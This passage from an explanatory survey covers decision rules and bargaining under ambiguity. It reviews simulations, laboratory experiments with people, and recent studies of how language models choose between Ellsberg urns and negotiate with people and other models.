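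Everyone takes part in this equilibrium, but fewer people may trade. For example, a buyer who values the item at 30 and a seller who values it at 20 would trade at a single price of 25, but not if the buyer names 15 and the seller names 35. If all values in each range were in fact equally likely and independent, the two-price equilibrium would produce a sale about 44 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent at a single price of 25. The average gain from trade would be 7.2 instead of 8.4.

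### Which rules survive in a population

Theorists chose the games in these examples to make a point. In *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, Galeazzi and Rich (2025) instead tested decision rules on large numbers of random games. Their simulated agents occupy half the cells of a 400-cell grid. Each cell holds a game with payoffs between 0 and 100 and a random credal set for the other player's move. Neighbors play each other for 50 rounds. The 10 percent of agents with the lowest total payoffs then die, and rules that have earned more get more of the replacements.

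The main competitors are maxmin, expected utility, and a form of minimax regret that compares averages under each distribution in the credal set. An expected-utility agent draws one distribution at random from the credal set and treats it as true. The population also includes altruistic agents, which maximize the sum of both players' payoffs, and agents that choose at random. Galeazzi and Rich ran each setting 100 times, for up to 500 generations.

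| Setting | 3 options | 7 options |
|---|---|---|
| One agent choosing alone | regret strongest | expected utility strongest |
| Random two-player games | the three main rules about equal | expected utility strongest |
| Coordination games | maxmin strongest | maxmin and regret about equal |

In the coordination games, where the best reply to any move is the same move, either maxmin or regret always took over the population quickly. This could have been an artifact, since agents with the same credal set and rule choose the same move, while expected-utility agents with different beliefs may not. Galeazzi and Rich therefore gave all the expected-utility agents in a game the same distribution, but those agents still rarely survived. They now coordinated, but often on a poor outcome because their arbitrary beliefs made it seem likely. The cautious agents had no such beliefs and paid more attention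 to the payoffs.

The result is weaker evidence against Bayesians than it appears. The expected-utility agents never learn, so they keep their random beliefs despite 50 rounds of contrary experience. A Bayesian that counted its neighbors' moves would soon do better. The simulations do support the narrower claim that, in a first encounter, an agent may be better off with no precise belief than with an arbitrary one.

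The claim game also isn't a pure coordination game, because the best reply to 70 is 30. It has more in common with a game that Galeazzi and Rich use to show how maxmin agents and regret minimizers can choose differently. Each player chooses one of two moves. Each gets 1 if both choose the first move and 0 if both choose the second. If they differ, the one who chose the second gets 5 and the other gets 2. Maxmin agents choose the first move and regret minimizers choose the second, so when the two meet, the regret minimizer gets 5 and the maxmin agent gets 2.

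The same thing can happen to a population of maxmin agents in the claim game. Suppose everyone claims 30 and a few agents start claiming 70. The newcomers earn 70 at first, so they multiply until they make up 4/7 of the population. At that point both kinds average 30 per encounter, and about a third of all encounters are clashes between two claims of 70. The maxmin agents still get 30, but their caution has let agents spread who get nothing when they meet each other. A few agents claiming 50 couldn't spread in this population, because they would average only 21.

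### When caution keeps the peace and when it invites exploitation

Whether the other side can exploit an agent's caution depends first on the payoffs. In the claim game, a lower claim by one agent leaves more for the other, but in many joint projects one agent's caution gives the other nothing extra. Hartmann and Kelsey describe two people who each get 2 from meeting at a cinema, 1 from meeting at a restaurant, and 0 from staying at home. Going to the cinema alone means losing 4, and going to the restaurant alone means losing 1. With enough ambiguity, two pessimists both stay at home. If one is an optimist, that person may go to the restaurant alone and lose 1. The pessimist's caution benefits neither person, and both end up with less than they would get by meeting.

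In another of their examples, a group project gives everyone 1 if all members contribute. If anyone holds back, contributors lose 1 and the others get nothing. A fully pessimistic member who distrusts each of *n* others to degree 0.1 values contributing at 2 × 0.9ⁿ − 1. This is positive for up to six others and negative for seven or more, so the same level of doubt can prevent cooperation once the group is large enough.

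When one side's restraint benefits the other, a cautious side can be exploited unless the other is cautious too. In the claim game, both players claim 30 only if each one's distrust exceeds 4/7. Otherwise, a less cautious counterpart can take the 70, but it has to predict the agent's claim well because it gets nothing if the agent claims 50.

Secrecy protects a cautious agent, and it works best against a cautious counterpart. Suppose the counterpart believes that the agent will claim 30 with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, and 50 otherwise. A claim of 70 pays only if the agent claims 30, so a maxmin counterpart values it at 70 × 0.6 = 42 and claims the certain 50 instead. A Bayesian counterpart that uses the midpoint, 0.75, values the same claim at 52.5 and claims 70. If the counterpart can read the agent's program or watch it deal with many strangers, it can narrow this range.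 Once the whole range lies above 5/7, even a maxmin counterpart claims 70.

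## How people bargain when the odds are unknown

Whether a counterpart takes advantage of a cautious agent depends partly on how the counterpart handles its own ignorance. Laboratory experiments offer some evidence of how people do this. Participants have bargained without knowing what the prize was worth, what the other person would do, how much there was to divide, or which split was customary. In some of these experiments they knew the odds, so not all of the evidence concerns ambiguity in the strict sense.

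### An asset of unknown value

In the claim game, both players know there are 100 units to divide, but business partners who separate often don't know what their company is worth. In *Dissolving an ambiguous partnership*, Oechssler and Roomets (2023) studied this problem with 220 people in Heidelberg, mostly students. Each pair owned an asset in equal shares, and each partner had €10 in cash. The asset would pay €20 or nothing, depending on the color of a marble drawn from a bag of 20 blue and yellow marbles in unknown proportion. Whoever ended up with the asset chose the winning color, so the partners had little reason to suspect that the experimenters had rigged the bag.

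Everyone divided an asset in three ways, each time with a new partner:

- Free bargaining: the partners had five minutes to chat and propose who would get the asset and for what payment. If they didn't agree, they lost the asset and kept their cash.
- Texas shoot-out: one partner named a price for half the asset, and the other chose whether to buy or sell at that price.
- Auction: both partners bid for the other's half. The higher bidder got the asset and paid the midpoint of the two bids.

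To find out who valued the asset more, the researchers later asked each person what guaranteed payment they would consider as good as a similar bet on the same bag.

| Method | Asset went to the partner who valued it more | Share of the possible value achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | 64% | 85% |
| Texas shoot-out | 61% | 83% |
| Free bargaining | 45% | 58% |

Free bargaining did badly because 35 of the 110 pairs, or 32 percent, never reached an agreement. In one pair, a partner threatened to let the asset expire unless they got more than €17, and the other eventually let it expire. Pairs that did agree achieved slightly more of the possible value than pairs using the auction or the shoot-out. Part of free bargaining's worse overall result comes from the rules, since the other two methods always give the asset to someone.

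Oechssler and Roomets suspect that ambiguity caused the breakdowns. They compare their results with two similar experiments that had no ambiguous asset. In Kyle Hyndman's, more than 97 percent of pairs who could chat reached a deal within four minutes. In Ingersoll and Roomets's, which used nearly the same software, about 10 percent failed. Ambiguity may cause breakdowns because some people value an ambiguous asset so little that they make offers their partners won't accept. On average, participants in Heidelberg valued a chance to win €15 at €6.78 when it depended on a fair coin and at €5.80 when it depended on the bag. About 44 percent valued the bet on the bag less than the bet on the coin, 45 percent valued them equally, and 11 percent valued the bet on the bag more.

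But this compares separate experiments with different participants and stakes. The Heidelberg experiment had no group bargaining over an asset with known odds, so it can't separate the effect of ambiguity from that of risk.

Risk alone can cause negotiations to break down. In *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014) had 48 students in Maastricht bargain over a pie whose average size was always €20. One player in each pair received a fixed payment, and the other received whatever was left once the computer had drawn the actual size. The players had four minutes to agree on the payment and could exchange offers but not messages.

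| Possible sizes of the pie, all equally likely | Pairs that disagreed | Average agreed payment |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | 4.2% | €10.16 |
| €16, €20 or €24 | 6.2% | €9.68 |
| €16 or €24 | 14.6% | €9.61 |
| €12, €20 or €28 | 10.4% | €9.09 |
| €12 or €28 | 18.8% | €8.80 |

Only the riskiest pie produced significantly more disagreement than the certain one. The players also disagreed about what was fair. For the riskiest pie, the players who bore the risk thought, on average, that €8.06 was a fair payment to the other player, while those who received the payment thought €9.58 was fair. The Heidelberg asset could be worth €20 or nothing, a much wider spread than €12 to €28, so bargaining over it might have failed often even with known odds. Repeating the Heidelberg experiment with a second group that knows the bag holds ten marbles of each color would test this.

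The auction also allows a test of the maxmin rule. A maxmin bidder offers half of what the whole asset is worth to them, so if it is worth €12, they bid €6. If they win, they pay at most €6 for the asset, and if they lose, they receive at least €6. Any other bid could leave them with less than €6. In the experiment, bids rose by only 14 cents for each extra euro of value, rather than the 50 cents expected under the rule. Errors in measuring people's values would also make bids appear to rise less with value, so it is unclear how far people were from the maxmin rule.

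### Not knowing how the other person will respond

An experiment in Jena with 716 participants focused on uncertainty about the other player. Player A offered player B part of a pie of 100 units, and B set the lowest offer they would accept. If A offered less than that, the game either went to a second stage, with a known probability *p*, or ended with both players getting nothing. In the second stage, B divided a smaller pie of *N* units and kept B's share even if A rejected the rest. Participants made their choices for 25 combinations of *N* and *p*, each ranging from 5 to 95, and learned no results along the way.

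If both players care only about money and can work backward, B will keep almost the whole second pie, so A should offer about *N* × *p* in the first stage, or about 56 when the second pie (*N*) is 75 and the chance of a second stage (*p*) is 75 percent. Average offers were higher than this prediction when the prediction was below 50 and lower when it was above 50. When *N* was 50 or more, most offers were close to half of the first pie whatever *p* was, but the lowest offer B would accept rose steeply with *p*. About 11 percent of A players always offered exactly 50, but only 2 percent of B players always asked for exactly 50.

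When the researchers matched players' choices at random, about a third of first stages ended in disagreement. The rate was between 40 and 50 percent when the second stage was both large and likely. Some of these disagreements were good for B. If *N* and *p* are both 95, B can expect about 89 units from the second stage, so B is better off rejecting an offer of 50.

The researchers argue that ambiguity made A players less responsive to *N* and *p*. Player A doesn't know what B will accept in the first stage or offer in the second, whereas B is unsure only of A's choice in the first stage. To measure responsiveness, the researchers estimated how much weight players gave to different probabilities of a second stage. If we leave aside a second estimated parameter that lowers all the weights, a typical A player treated chances of 10 and 90 percent as if they were about 32 and 51 percent, and a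 typical B player treated them as about 25 and 66 percent.

This evidence for the effect of ambiguity is indirect because the researchers inferred how much ambiguity each player faced from the player's role. The two roles also differ in bargaining power, and many A players may have offered 50 because they thought it was fair. The probability of a second stage was known, so a weak response to it doesn't show that people respond weakly to unknown odds.

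Another approach is to measure what people will give up so that their payoff doesn't depend on someone else's choice. Greiner (2023), in *Strategic uncertainty aversion in bargaining*, compared three ways of dividing money:

- In a dictator game, one person decides the split and the other has no say.
- In an ultimatum game, the other person can reject the split, and then both get nothing.
- In an impunity game, the other person can reject their own share, but the proposer still keeps the rest.

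*Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022) summarizes an earlier version of this work. People gave up a lot to avoid depending on their partner's decision, even when they thought the partner would probably decide in their favor. In the claim game, for example, someone might be 90 percent sure that a claim of 50 will succeed and still claim 30, giving up 15 units on average. This aversion may have been stronger than people's usual aversion to lotteries with unknown odds.

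### Offers when the pie is hidden

A bargainer may know what they would gain from an offer but not what the other side would gain. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, studied this situation with 374 people, who each played 30 rounds as a buyer or a seller. The item was worth 70 or 90 units to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30 to provide. The buyer made one offer, which the seller could accept or reject. Buyers always knew their own value and sellers their own cost, but the researchers varied whether each also knew the other's figure.

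The table gives average results for the last ten rounds. The possible gain is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and each side gets nothing from a rejected offer.

| Who knew both figures | Buyer's share of the possible gain | Seller's share | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.2% | 39.0% | 11.8% |
| Seller only | 53.8% | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| Buyer only | 54.9% | 34.5% | 10.6% |
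| Neither | 54.2% | 31.9% | 13.9% |

Offers fell when sellers couldn't see the buyer's value, mainly because buyers with a value of 90 made offers like those of buyers with a value of 70. When buyers knew the seller's cost, those with a value of 90 offered 6.8 units less on average if the seller couldn't see their value.

Sellers were somewhat more willing to accept a given offer when they had less information, but most of these differences were not statistically significant. The exception was that sellers who didn't know the buyer's value were 7.2 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer if the buyer didn't know the seller's cost either. Sellers may forgive an unfair offer more easily if the buyer could not have known it was unfair. Sellers who couldn't see the buyer's value also judged buyers too charitably, because they overestimated how many low offers came from buyers with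 a value of 70. Earlier experiments that hid the amount being divided generally found lower offers and higher acceptance too.

Everyone in this experiment knew that each value and each cost had a 50 percent chance, so it is evidence about risk and private information, not ambiguity. It is still a useful contrast with Heidelberg, where many negotiations broke down. A seller who accepted an offer here knew exactly what they would earn and could doubt only whether the deal was fair, whereas a partner who accepted the asset in Heidelberg didn't know what it would pay.

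### When no split is customary

Uncertainty about what counts as a reasonable deal can also affect bargaining. In an experiment at two Spanish universities, 562 people took part in 2,487 three-minute negotiations over €5, €10 or €15. When the two sides were in equal positions, 69 percent of agreements split the money exactly evenly. The researchers then made one side stronger by paying it if the talks failed, showing both sides that it had done better on an earlier task, or telling only that side how much money there was. Agreements varied much more in all three versions, because an even split no longer seemed natural and nothing obvious replaced it.

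The study tested whether unclear norms widen differences between men and women. It found no clear difference when the two sides had equal positions. When positions were unequal, agreement was about 10 percent less likely if the weaker side was a man than if it was a woman. Men got more when they did agree, so their total earnings did not differ significantly from women's.

The researchers repeated the experiment for two of the unequal versions, this time showing people the most common agreement from earlier sessions. Agreements then varied less, and men were no longer significantly less likely than women to reach one. But the change in the gap between men and women was not itself statistically significant.

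The unequal versions changed bargaining power as well as the norm, so they can't isolate the effect of an unclear norm. Showing past agreements is a cleaner test because it changes only what people know. The result suggests that a public record of earlier deals can give strangers something to coordinate on.

### Aversion and insensitivity

When odds are unknown, people may show ambiguity-generated insensitivity, or a-insensitivity, as well as ambiguity aversion, and the two are easy to confuse. A-insensitive people treat different likelihoods as more alike than they are, so they give unlikely events too much weight and likely events too little.

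Suppose three people all believe that a counterpart in the claim game will claim 30 with probability 0.1, 50 with probability 0.6 and 70 with probability 0.3. We offer each person a prize if a given event occurs, and ask what known chance of winning the same prize would be equally good. In this example, the averse person's answer is the event's probability minus 0.1, and the insensitive person's answer is halfway between the event's probability and one half.

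| The prize depends on the counterpart | Neutral person | Averse person | Insensitive person |
|---|---|---|---|
| claiming 30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| claiming 50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| claiming 70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| not claiming 30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| not claiming 50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| not claiming 70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If people use these numbers as odds when they play, one choice may not reveal which type of person made it. A claim of 50 succeeds unless the counterpart claims 70, so the averse and the insensitive person both value it at 50 × 0.6 = 30. But a claim of 70 succeeds only if the counterpart claims 30, and it is worth nothing to the averse person, 21 to the insensitive person and 7 to the neutral person.

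An observer can measure both traits without knowing what a person believes. The average of the first three rows and the average of the last three add up to 1 for the neutral and the insensitive person but only to 0.8 for the averse person. The difference between the two averages is 1/3 for the neutral and the averse person but 1/6 for the insensitive person. Beliefs cancel out of the averages because the probabilities of the three claims always add up to 1.

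Li, Turmunkh and Wakker used belief-free measures of this kind to study trust, where one person must decide whether to rely on another. Ambiguity aversion led people to prefer the safe choice, while insensitivity made them less likely to act on their beliefs. Insensitivity has this effect because it weakens the response to changes in probability. In the table, if the probability that the counterpart won't claim 70 rises from 0.7 to 0.9 after new evidence, the averse person's figure rises by the full 0.2, but the insensitive person's rises by only 0.1.

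### Whether people avoid unpredictable opponents

Other experiments use games without bargaining, which makes it easier to control what people know about their opponents. In *Ambiguous games*, Pulford and Colman (2007) offered 195 participants a choice between two games with strangers. In one, the stranger had no reason to prefer any move over another. In the other, the stranger was one of several types, each with a different move that was always best for it. People generally preferred the first game. Half of the participants knew that the types were equally likely, which gave both games the same odds. Among people who had to wait a week for the results, knowing this significantly reduced their aversion to the second game.

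People may also prefer safe moves because of ordinary risk aversion. Calford (2017), in *Uncertainty Aversion in Game Theory*, separated this from aversion to unknown odds using a game in which the main player chooses A, B or C and the opponent chooses X or Y. The table shows the main player's payoff in Canadian dollars.

| | Opponent plays X | Opponent plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 14 |
| B | 14 | 25 |
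| C | 18 | 18 |

Whatever probability the player assigns to X, at least one of A and B pays $19.50 or more on average, so a player who is neutral toward risk and ambiguity never chooses C. A maxmin player who knows nothing about the opponent chooses C, because A and B could each pay only $14. If the opponent expects the player to avoid C, the opponent should play X, and the player should then choose A.

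The experiment had 206 participants. Calford measured ambiguity aversion by testing whether participants would give up 10 cents of a $30 prize to bet on an urn with known contents. He measured risk aversion with a choice among three other bets. The analysis covers 116 people who passed every comprehension check and whose risk test results were clear enough to classify.

| | Chose A, not ambiguity averse | Chose A, ambiguity averse |
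|---|---|---|
| Low risk aversion | 74% of 57 people | 58% of 19 people |
| High risk aversion | 61% of 18 people | 41% of 22 people |

Compared with the 74 percent in the first cell, only the drop to 41 percent is statistically significant. Neither kind of aversion has a clear effect alone, but with groups of 18 and 19 people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The two also tend to occur together. About 55 percent of people with high risk aversion were ambiguity averse, compared with 25 percent of the others. Researchers who measure only one will therefore attribute some of the other's effect to it.

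Calford also had about 130 other people play as the opponent after seeing choices the main player had made in the earlier tests. They responded to the main player's attitudes, but more to risk aversion than to ambiguity aversion.

Bruttel and colleagues tried to separate people's beliefs from their optimism or pessimism and from any dislike of depending on another person. They had 228 people in Berlin, including a pilot group, play two games with the same possible payoffs. One move paid €15 or €20, and the other paid €5 or €25. In the first game, a stag hunt, each player got the higher amount for their move if both chose the same move. In the second, a market-entry game, they got it if they chose different moves. Participants also valued lotteries with these payoffs, some with known odds and some with unknown.

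The researchers describe the value of a move as

(π + α) × *u*(higher payoff) + (1 − π − α) × *u*(lower payoff) − δ,

where π is the probability that the player gives to the higher payoff of the chosen move. The number α measures optimism about that outcome, and is negative for a pessimist. The number δ measures dislike of the source of the uncertainty. For the other move, the two weights swap places, because it pays its higher amount exactly when the chosen move pays its lower one.

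To estimate α and δ, the researchers asked people what sure payment would be as good as each move, chosen or not. Suppose a player of the stag hunt cares only about average payoffs and believes that the partner will choose the move that pays €5 or €25 with probability 0.7. That move is then worth €19 to the player, and the other is worth €16.50. Pessimism of 0.1 changes these values to €17 each, while a dislike of 1 changes them to €18 and €15.50. Pessimism therefore moves the two values in opposite directions, while dislike lowers both.

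The typical participant neither liked nor disliked depending on another person. Most people were pessimistic about getting the outcome they wanted in the stag hunt and optimistic in the market-entry game. Their attitudes in the stag hunt were close to their attitudes toward lotteries with unknown odds. The claim game has features of both games, because two claims of 50 are compatible and so are claims of 70 and 30, so we can't infer from these results whether people would be optimistic or pessimistic in it.

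### Why the results conflict

Pulford and Colman found a clear aversion to depending on someone else's choice, as did Greiner, but the Berlin experiment found none in its typical participant. Part of the disagreement may be about terms. If someone thinks a partner will probably accept an offer but acts as though rejection were more likely than they think, this is aversion to strategic uncertainty under Greiner's approach, but it can be classed as pessimism in the Berlin model.

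Terms don't explain all of it. Bruttel and colleagues note that Asen Ivanov found that 32 percent of people in one set of games liked strategic uncertainty and 22 percent were averse to it. By contrast, David Kelsey and Sara le Roux found that people in a coordination game were more averse to ambiguity about an opponent than to ambiguity in lotteries. Chen's experiments suggest that how much people think the opponent knows may also matter.

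People also find some opponents more ambiguous than others. Calford reports that Eichberger and colleagues found that people treated "grannies" as a greater source of ambiguity than game theorists. A person's attitude to unknown odds therefore seems to depend on the game and the opponent, so a single measure of caution from an urn experiment is unlikely to predict how that person will bargain.

### Designing agents that bargain with people

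A designer can use these experiments to narrow an agent's credal set. When the two sides are in equal positions and both can see how much there is to divide, an agent has good reason to expect many people to accept an even split. If the positions are unequal, the agent should consider a wider range of behavior, unless the person can see what others have agreed to in similar cases.

The experiments also support giving negotiations a fallback. If the Heidelberg pairs that failed to agree had gone on to the auction and done as well in it as the average pair, the asset would have produced about 86 percent of its possible value, compared with 58 percent with free bargaining alone. This assumes that the fallback wouldn't change the bargaining. As with safe Pareto improvements, people might demand more if they had less to lose by failing to agree.

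The case for copying people's habits is weaker. The experiments don't settle whether an agent should be ambiguity averse. Insensitivity is easier to judge, because an agent that responds too little to evidence will keep claiming 30 after it has good reason to claim 50. A designer could test for insensitivity by offering the agent the six bets in the table above, without knowing what the agent believes about its counterpart.

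The participants in these experiments were mostly students who bargained with other people for a few minutes over small sums. None bargained with an AI agent. If people find grannies harder to predict than game theorists, they may well treat software differently from both. A designer would need new experiments to learn how cautious people are when they bargain with an AI.

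## How AI models choose and bargain under ambiguity

A designer also needs to know how cautious the AI agent is. The infra-Bayesian agent follows a decision rule that researchers wrote for it, but an agent built on a language model, a program trained on human writing to produce text, starts with whatever habits it picked up in training. Researchers have begun to look for those habits by giving models the same choices that psychologists and economists give people.

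### Ellsberg's urns

In two studies from 2026, most of the language models avoided Ellsberg's unknown urn far more consistently than people do. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) let models bet on either an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. A sample prompt offers $30 for drawing red from either urn. The models were mostly small and free for anyone to download (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B). Most of the models tested chose the known urn nearly every time. Qwen3-8B was erratic, and one version of Olmo3-7B looked neutral only because it mostly chose by the order of the options.

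This preference doesn't seem to come from a general dislike of gambling. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it chose between a sure amount and a gamble with known odds almost exactly by average payoff. It also showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains.

The sample prompt pays only for red, so a model that expected slightly fewer red balls than black ones in the unknown urn would choose the known urn even if it were not averse to ambiguity. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about both colors, as Ellsberg did. Its prompt has the model choose between Ellsberg's two urns for a $20 bet on red, and then again for a $20 bet on black.

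GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each received this prompt 100 times. All four models chose the known urn for both colors in every run, which no single probability for red can explain. In the Heidelberg experiment, only about 44 percent of people valued a bet on the unknown bag less than a bet on a fair coin.

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones. It is also weaker evidence than the same answer from 400 people, because repeating one prompt measures only how consistently a model answers that prompt. A slightly different prompt might get a different answer.

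### A stable attitude or a familiar answer

Ellsberg's urns appear in many textbooks and articles, usually with the finding that most people prefer the urn whose proportions are known. A model could therefore choose that urn because its training data described people doing so. Bini and colleagues' prompt is close enough to the original for a model to recognize it.

Another of their experiments suggests that this kind of imitation happens. They told twelve models to think like a rational investor who maximizes expected utility, then asked them questions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous. In some runs, they added a summary of the mistakes people typically make on such questions. The summary made rational answers about 29 percentage points less likely and human-like answers about 20 points more likely. The questions all had known odds, so we can't be sure that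 the same happens with Ellsberg's urns.

Tak and colleagues' results also raise doubts about how stable the attitude is, because the two ways they tried to make Qwen3-4B "sad" moved its choices in opposite directions. Telling it to act sad slightly strengthened its preference for the known urn. Altering its internal activity to produce sadness weakened the preference, especially when the prize was large. A change with mood doesn't by itself prove that an attitude is fake, since sadness has been found to reduce ambiguity aversion in people too.

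Varying the prize would be a better test. Suppose a bet on the known urn has a 50 percent chance of paying $100, so it is worth $50 on average. A maxmin agent that estimates the unknown urn is 40 to 60 percent red should switch to that urn once its prize exceeds $125, because 0.4 × $125 = $50. A model with a stable attitude toward ambiguity should switch at about the same prize for either color, and whether the story is about urns, suppliers or delivery times, while a model that is only repeating a familiar answer might not.

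A trick question would also help, such as a prompt that adds that at least 60 of the 100 balls in the unknown urn are red. That urn is then better for a bet on red, whatever the exact number of red balls. A model that still chooses the known urn has probably recognized the problem without reading it closely.

### How closely choices follow expected utility

A model may also depart from expected utility because its choices are partly random. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures this with a formula in which the probability of choosing option *a* is

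exp(*s* × *EU*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*s* × *EU*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all the options and *s* is the agent's sensitivity. If *s* is zero, the agent chooses at random. As *s* grows, it chooses the option with the highest expected utility more and more reliably.

Helzner gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choices among 30 urn gambles with prizes of up to $3, some with clear odds and some with ambiguous ones. Each model made 300 choices at each of five temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is.

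GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity fell from about 110 at a temperature of 0 to about 52 at 1.5. If two gambles' expected utilities differed by 0.02 on the study's scale, then under the formula the model would choose the better one about 90 percent of the time at a temperature of 0 and 74 percent at 1.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates ranged from 53 to 85 without a clear trend, but the data were too noisy to rule one out.

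Helzner points out that these figures can't show whether either model is ambiguity averse. The method estimates a model's beliefs along with its sensitivity, so a model that avoids ambiguous gambles may look like a very consistent expected-utility maximizer with pessimistic beliefs about those gambles. Distinguishing ambiguity aversion from pessimism would require a formula with a separate term for ambiguity, such as the weight on the worst case in alpha-maxmin.

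The result still matters to someone building a bargaining agent, because an agent run at a high temperature may sometimes make a claim that its own reasoning doesn't favor. This is different from the deliberate randomizing that helped in the claim game, because nobody has chosen the odds of each claim.

### Bargaining when the model knows the odds

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), the largest of three studies on bargaining, gives models the probabilities. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Delay reduces a deal's value. If a side's discount factor is 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 81 percent of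 the same deal in the first.

Liang and Xu compare the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays a best reply given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever possible. In this equilibrium, if the buyer goes first, the two sides agree at once. If the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts its offer and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

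In the main experiment, each of nine models negotiated against a copy of itself, for a total of 2,160 negotiations.

| Models | Agreed | Average rounds | Share of possible gain | Share after discounting | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
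| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | none |

The models in the first row were flagships in late 2025, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced theirs. Even so, they captured almost all the available gains, except what they lost through delay. How much delay matters depends on the situation. Two programs, for example, can exchange several offers in seconds. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test. The loss-making deals in the third row are a more serious problem, because in each one a side accepted a contract that left it worse off than no deal. A simple automatic check on profit would prevent this.

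The split of the gain between buyer and seller depended on which company made the model. When models played copies of themselves, buyers got about 40 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the flagship models faced models from other companies, Gemini-3-Pro kept 48 percent of the gain as a seller and Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent.

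An agent that could identify the model behind its counterpart might therefore be able to narrow its credal set, but the model's name alone wouldn't be enough. The discount factors in the prompt accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the two sides' shares of the gain that the experiment's design could explain. Limiting the two sides to exchanging numbers also raised the buyer's share for GPT-5-mini from 41.9 to 51.3 percent.

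### Knowing what the counterpart wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that when an agent was unsure what its counterpart would do, learning more about the counterpart often didn't help. Two copies of Qwen3-235B-A22B negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including the price, delivery date and warranty. Each side had randomly drawn priorities, and the conditions differed in who saw a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each condition included 100 negotiations. In the table, 0 is the value of walking away and 1 is a side's ideal deal.

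| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's average | Seller's average | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. If these averages cover only completed deals, as those in the study's second experiment do, counting each failure as 0 removes the buyer's improvement (0.56 compared with 0.57) and lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31. The difference in failure rates could be partly due to chance, but every failure left both sides worse off than any deal within their limits would have.

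The models understood the lists. Cosentino and colleagues checked the models' reasoning before each offer against the other side's real priorities. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers were right more than 70 percent of the time, while informed sellers improved more slowly. But when making offers, sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting anything valuable in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

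The researchers then required both sides to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. This didn't make the deals more efficient. When both sides had the lists, failures rose from 13 to 20 percent, although that difference could be due to chance.

The study used one main model, and stronger ones may do better. But it shows why a designer should test an agent's choices as well as its beliefs. In the partial-knowledge claim game, a maxmin agent should raise its claim from 30 to 50 if it learns that the probability of a 70 is at most 0.39 rather than at most 0.5. A language model might report the new limit correctly and still claim 30. One remedy would be to have the model estimate the probability range and let ordinary code apply the decision rule.

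### Offers to a person or another AI

The ultimatum game comes closer to strategic ambiguity, because a proposer must make an offer without knowing what the other player will accept. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models divide sums from $10 to $10,000. The prompts specified whether the other player was a person or an AI, but not the lowest share that player would accept. The model either played for itself or advised a person. In separate prompts, it took the responder's side and named the lowest acceptable share.

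| Model | Average offer | Average minimum accepted | Change in offer if the responder is human |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33% | 16% | +27 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% | −24 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% | +7 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% | +13 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% | −2 points |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% | +7 points |

People in such experiments usually offer a little over 40 percent. Each of the six models offered more, on average, than the minimum it would have accepted. Their explanation was often that a generous offer was safer because the responder's minimum was unknown. In one case, Mistral 7B advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI.

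That advice is hard to defend even as a cautious choice. Offering half would leave the person with $5 if the responder accepts, so its expected payoff is higher than a certain $1 if the chance of acceptance is above 20 percent. A maxmin proposer would give away $9 only if it thought the responder might well reject anything less. Even offering $9 isn't safe if the responder might reject that too.

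GPT-5 mini made the opposite mistake. When it advised a person who was facing another person, it recommended offering only a few percent. If people reject offers below 25 percent, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, a user who followed this advice would lose about 92 percent of the achievable payoff. The model seems to have relied on the textbook prediction that a rational responder accepts any positive amount, which is a confident belief to hold about a stranger.

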